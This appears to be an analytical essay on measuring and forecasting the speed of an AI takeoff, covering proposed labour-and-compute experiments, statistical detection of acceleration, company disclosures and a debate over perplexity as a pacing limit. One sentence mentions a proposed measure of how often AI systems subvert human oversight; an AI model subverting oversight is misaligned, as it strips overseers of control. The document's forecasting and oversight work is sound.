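A company could vary the number of AI researchers in the same experiment, and it would need to, because changing one input can't separate the effect of duplicated work from that of difficulty replacing experiments. Suppose a company gives a team ten times as many AI agents and no more compute. If the agents don't duplicate one another's work (λ = 1) but can't easily replace experiments (σ = 0.5), progress becomes 1.82 times as fast. If they can replace experiments fairly easily (σ = 1) but often duplicate work (λ = 0.5), it becomes 1.78 times as fast, a difference too small for any real experiment to detect.

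Giving another team ten times as many agents and ten times as much compute would show whether a shortage of compute limits progress. If progress became ten times as fast, that would mean takeoff depends on how quickly companies can get chips. If it became only 3.2 times as fast, that would mean more copies of the same model help little even with plenty of chips, so a fast takeoff would require better models.

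The experiment also has to be large. The table uses the earlier formula, with equal weights, to show how much research effort rises when a company adds AI labour but no compute.

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 6.0 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 32 times | No limit |

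The middle column matches a case in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers makes software progress only about 30 times as fast. With ten times the labour, this case looks almost the same as one with no limit on the speed-up. An experiment at that scale could rule out a severe bottleneck, but showing whether a mild one exists would take hundreds of times more labour. Ruling out the severe one might be enough for forecasting takeoff, since a 30-fold speed-up would compress years of progress into months.

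A third group could use a better model with the same number of agents and the same compute. Ho and Whitfill point out that nobody knows whether making researchers twice as smart helps as much as doubling their number. If each new model achieved much more with the same resources, Bostrom's feedback could work even if extra copies added little.

These experiments avoid a problem that METR had with human programmers. According to Kwa, METR couldn't run a proper randomised trial because AI had become so helpful that programmers preferred to use it. Here every group uses AI, and only the amount differs. But to measure how quickly ideas get harder to find, the company would have to repeat the experiment over several generations of models, because a few weeks is too short.

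### Testing whether small findings transfer

Ho and Whitfill also propose testing directly whether small experiments predict what works in large models. A company could develop improvements on small models, then measure how much compute each improvement saves in training models ten, a hundred and a thousand times larger.

If the savings persist as size increases, compute is a weaker bottleneck than it looks. If they shrink steadily, researchers will have to keep running large experiments, and takeoff will depend more on the supply of chips.

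The company should also try some ideas on large models even if they failed on small ones, because changes such as the transformer help mainly at large scale. Testing only the ideas that worked on small models would miss such changes and make small experiments look more reliable than they are.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data, rather than better algorithms, may account for most software progress. To check, researchers could train one model with old algorithms on new data and another with new algorithms on old data. Ho and Whitfill would think a software explosion less likely if most of the gain came from data. The source of the data also matters, because AI can generate and check mathematical problems by itself but can't do that with medical records.

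### How long a series would have to be

Companies may never run these experiments, in which case forecasters would have to watch the trend for acceleration. Li and colleagues used a simple model to work out how long it would take to detect. In the model, improvements arrive one at a time after random waits. The average wait stays the same if growth is exponential, but gets shorter after each improvement if growth is accelerating. An observer records the waits and has to decide which is happening, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

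If progress accelerates as in the Cambridge calculation, with each improvement doubling AI's efficiency, the observer needs nine improvements, which take 17.3 months on average. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and on average only 1.7 months remain before the model reaches infinity.

It takes this long because the waits between improvements vary so much by chance. Even at a constant rate, about one wait in five would be shorter than a month and one in seven longer than nine months, so a few quick improvements in a row are weak evidence that the rate has risen.

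Smaller improvements make acceleration easier to detect. If each one has an eighth of the effect, the observer needs about four times as many, but they arrive eight times as often. With improvements of 1%, the observer needs 130, which take 6.6 months to arrive, leaving about ten months.

This assumes an unusually well-informed observer, who knows the starting rate and the strength of the acceleration and sees every improvement. Li and colleagues' calculations suggest, but don't prove, that an observer who didn't know the starting rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. For doublings, that would be about 14, leaving roughly two weeks.

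Li and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations rather than forecasts of AI. Still, people outside the companies see only a few major releases a year, so their position is much closer to the case of doublings. A company that logs every small gain could recognise acceleration many months earlier. Neither the company nor outsiders could tell from the timing alone whether AI had caused the acceleration.

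### Measures that companies could report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, proposes measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Several concern human oversight, such as how often AI systems subvert it. The most useful for forecasting takeoff speed are how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, how it divides its compute, and what share of research spending goes to capital such as computers rather than to staff.

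If AI companies published what share of their spending goes to compute and what share goes to staff, forecasters could use those figures instead of estimates to repeat Whitfill and Wu's test of whether compute can replace staff.

Data on how researchers spend their time would also be useful, because it would show how well code substitutes for their other work. Kwa calculates that if Anthropic's code output really rose eightfold, and researchers used to spend half their time coding, a fall in that share to 17% would mean that code is a poor substitute, and a rise to 83% that it is a good one. Companies would also have to check how wordy the new code is, because programmers using AI in METR's early-2025 trial wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task.

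Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments could collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps publishing only totals for the industry. Publishing only totals would protect companies but hide the differences between them. To test whether automation causes acceleration, forecasters need to know whether the companies that automate most also speed up most.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that an auditor verify the figures. Its example puts all research on AI capabilities into one category, which makes up 64% of the total. To help forecast takeoff speed, the disclosures would need to split that category into compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers.

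The most valuable measurement may be the growth rate of software efficiency at the leading companies. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion happened in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. A company could measure this growth by periodically training a new model to match an old one and reporting how much less compute the new one needed.

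### Perplexity

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed a different measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. It is measured after the model's main training and before any reinforcement learning, and lower is better. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics when this figure reached about 0.76.

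Unlike most benchmarks, perplexity has stayed informative from GPT-2 to today's models. OpenAI's curve steepens sharply in 2026. Pachocki attributes most of the change to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, so the steepening is weaker evidence for feedback than it looks. He proposed the measure mainly as a basis for shared limits that companies would not cross until they could monitor AI better.

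The curve is hard to use for forecasting takeoff, partly because some of any text is unpredictable and nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach. If that value were zero, going from 0.99 to 0.91 and going from 0.76 to 0.70 would each remove about 8% of the remaining distance. If it were 0.6, the first step would remove 21% and the second 38%. The same scores could therefore show steady progress or rapid acceleration. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

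Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but objected that this one ignores reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his examples, which use Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Index score |
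|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose 22 points while perplexity hardly moved. A limit based on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, and that they could easily game it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also object to gaming in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They note that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and that this model would have very high perplexity on ordinary text.

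Gaming perplexity matters less if companies report it only for information. Alongside an index, perplexity could help show whether a speed-up came from the main training or from later work. Perplexity alone can't measure takeoff, because a company could go through much of a takeoff with its models' perplexity almost unchanged.

### What outsiders can't learn

Outsiders can't see how good the best models are until companies release them. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Companies' own reports don't fully close this gap. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid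 slowdown calls, research group says*.

The evidence on bottlenecks is even less accessible. According to Infobae, METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously slow Anthropic in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times during the investigation and wasn't confident. Anthropic removed the analysis behind this judgement. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether METR found that AI researchers can manage with fewer experiments, which would support a software explosion, or only that Anthropic expects to have enough chips, which would fit a steady trend.

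Outsiders also can't calculate efficiency growth at the leading companies. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far less. That upper limit doesn't show how much compute each model needed to reach its score.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accepts that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. But some of the missing evidence would reveal little to rivals if published. An auditor could report how much faster research went with ten times as many agents, and with ten times the compute as well, without describing any methods. Rivals would learn whether to spend money on chips, but not how to build a better model.
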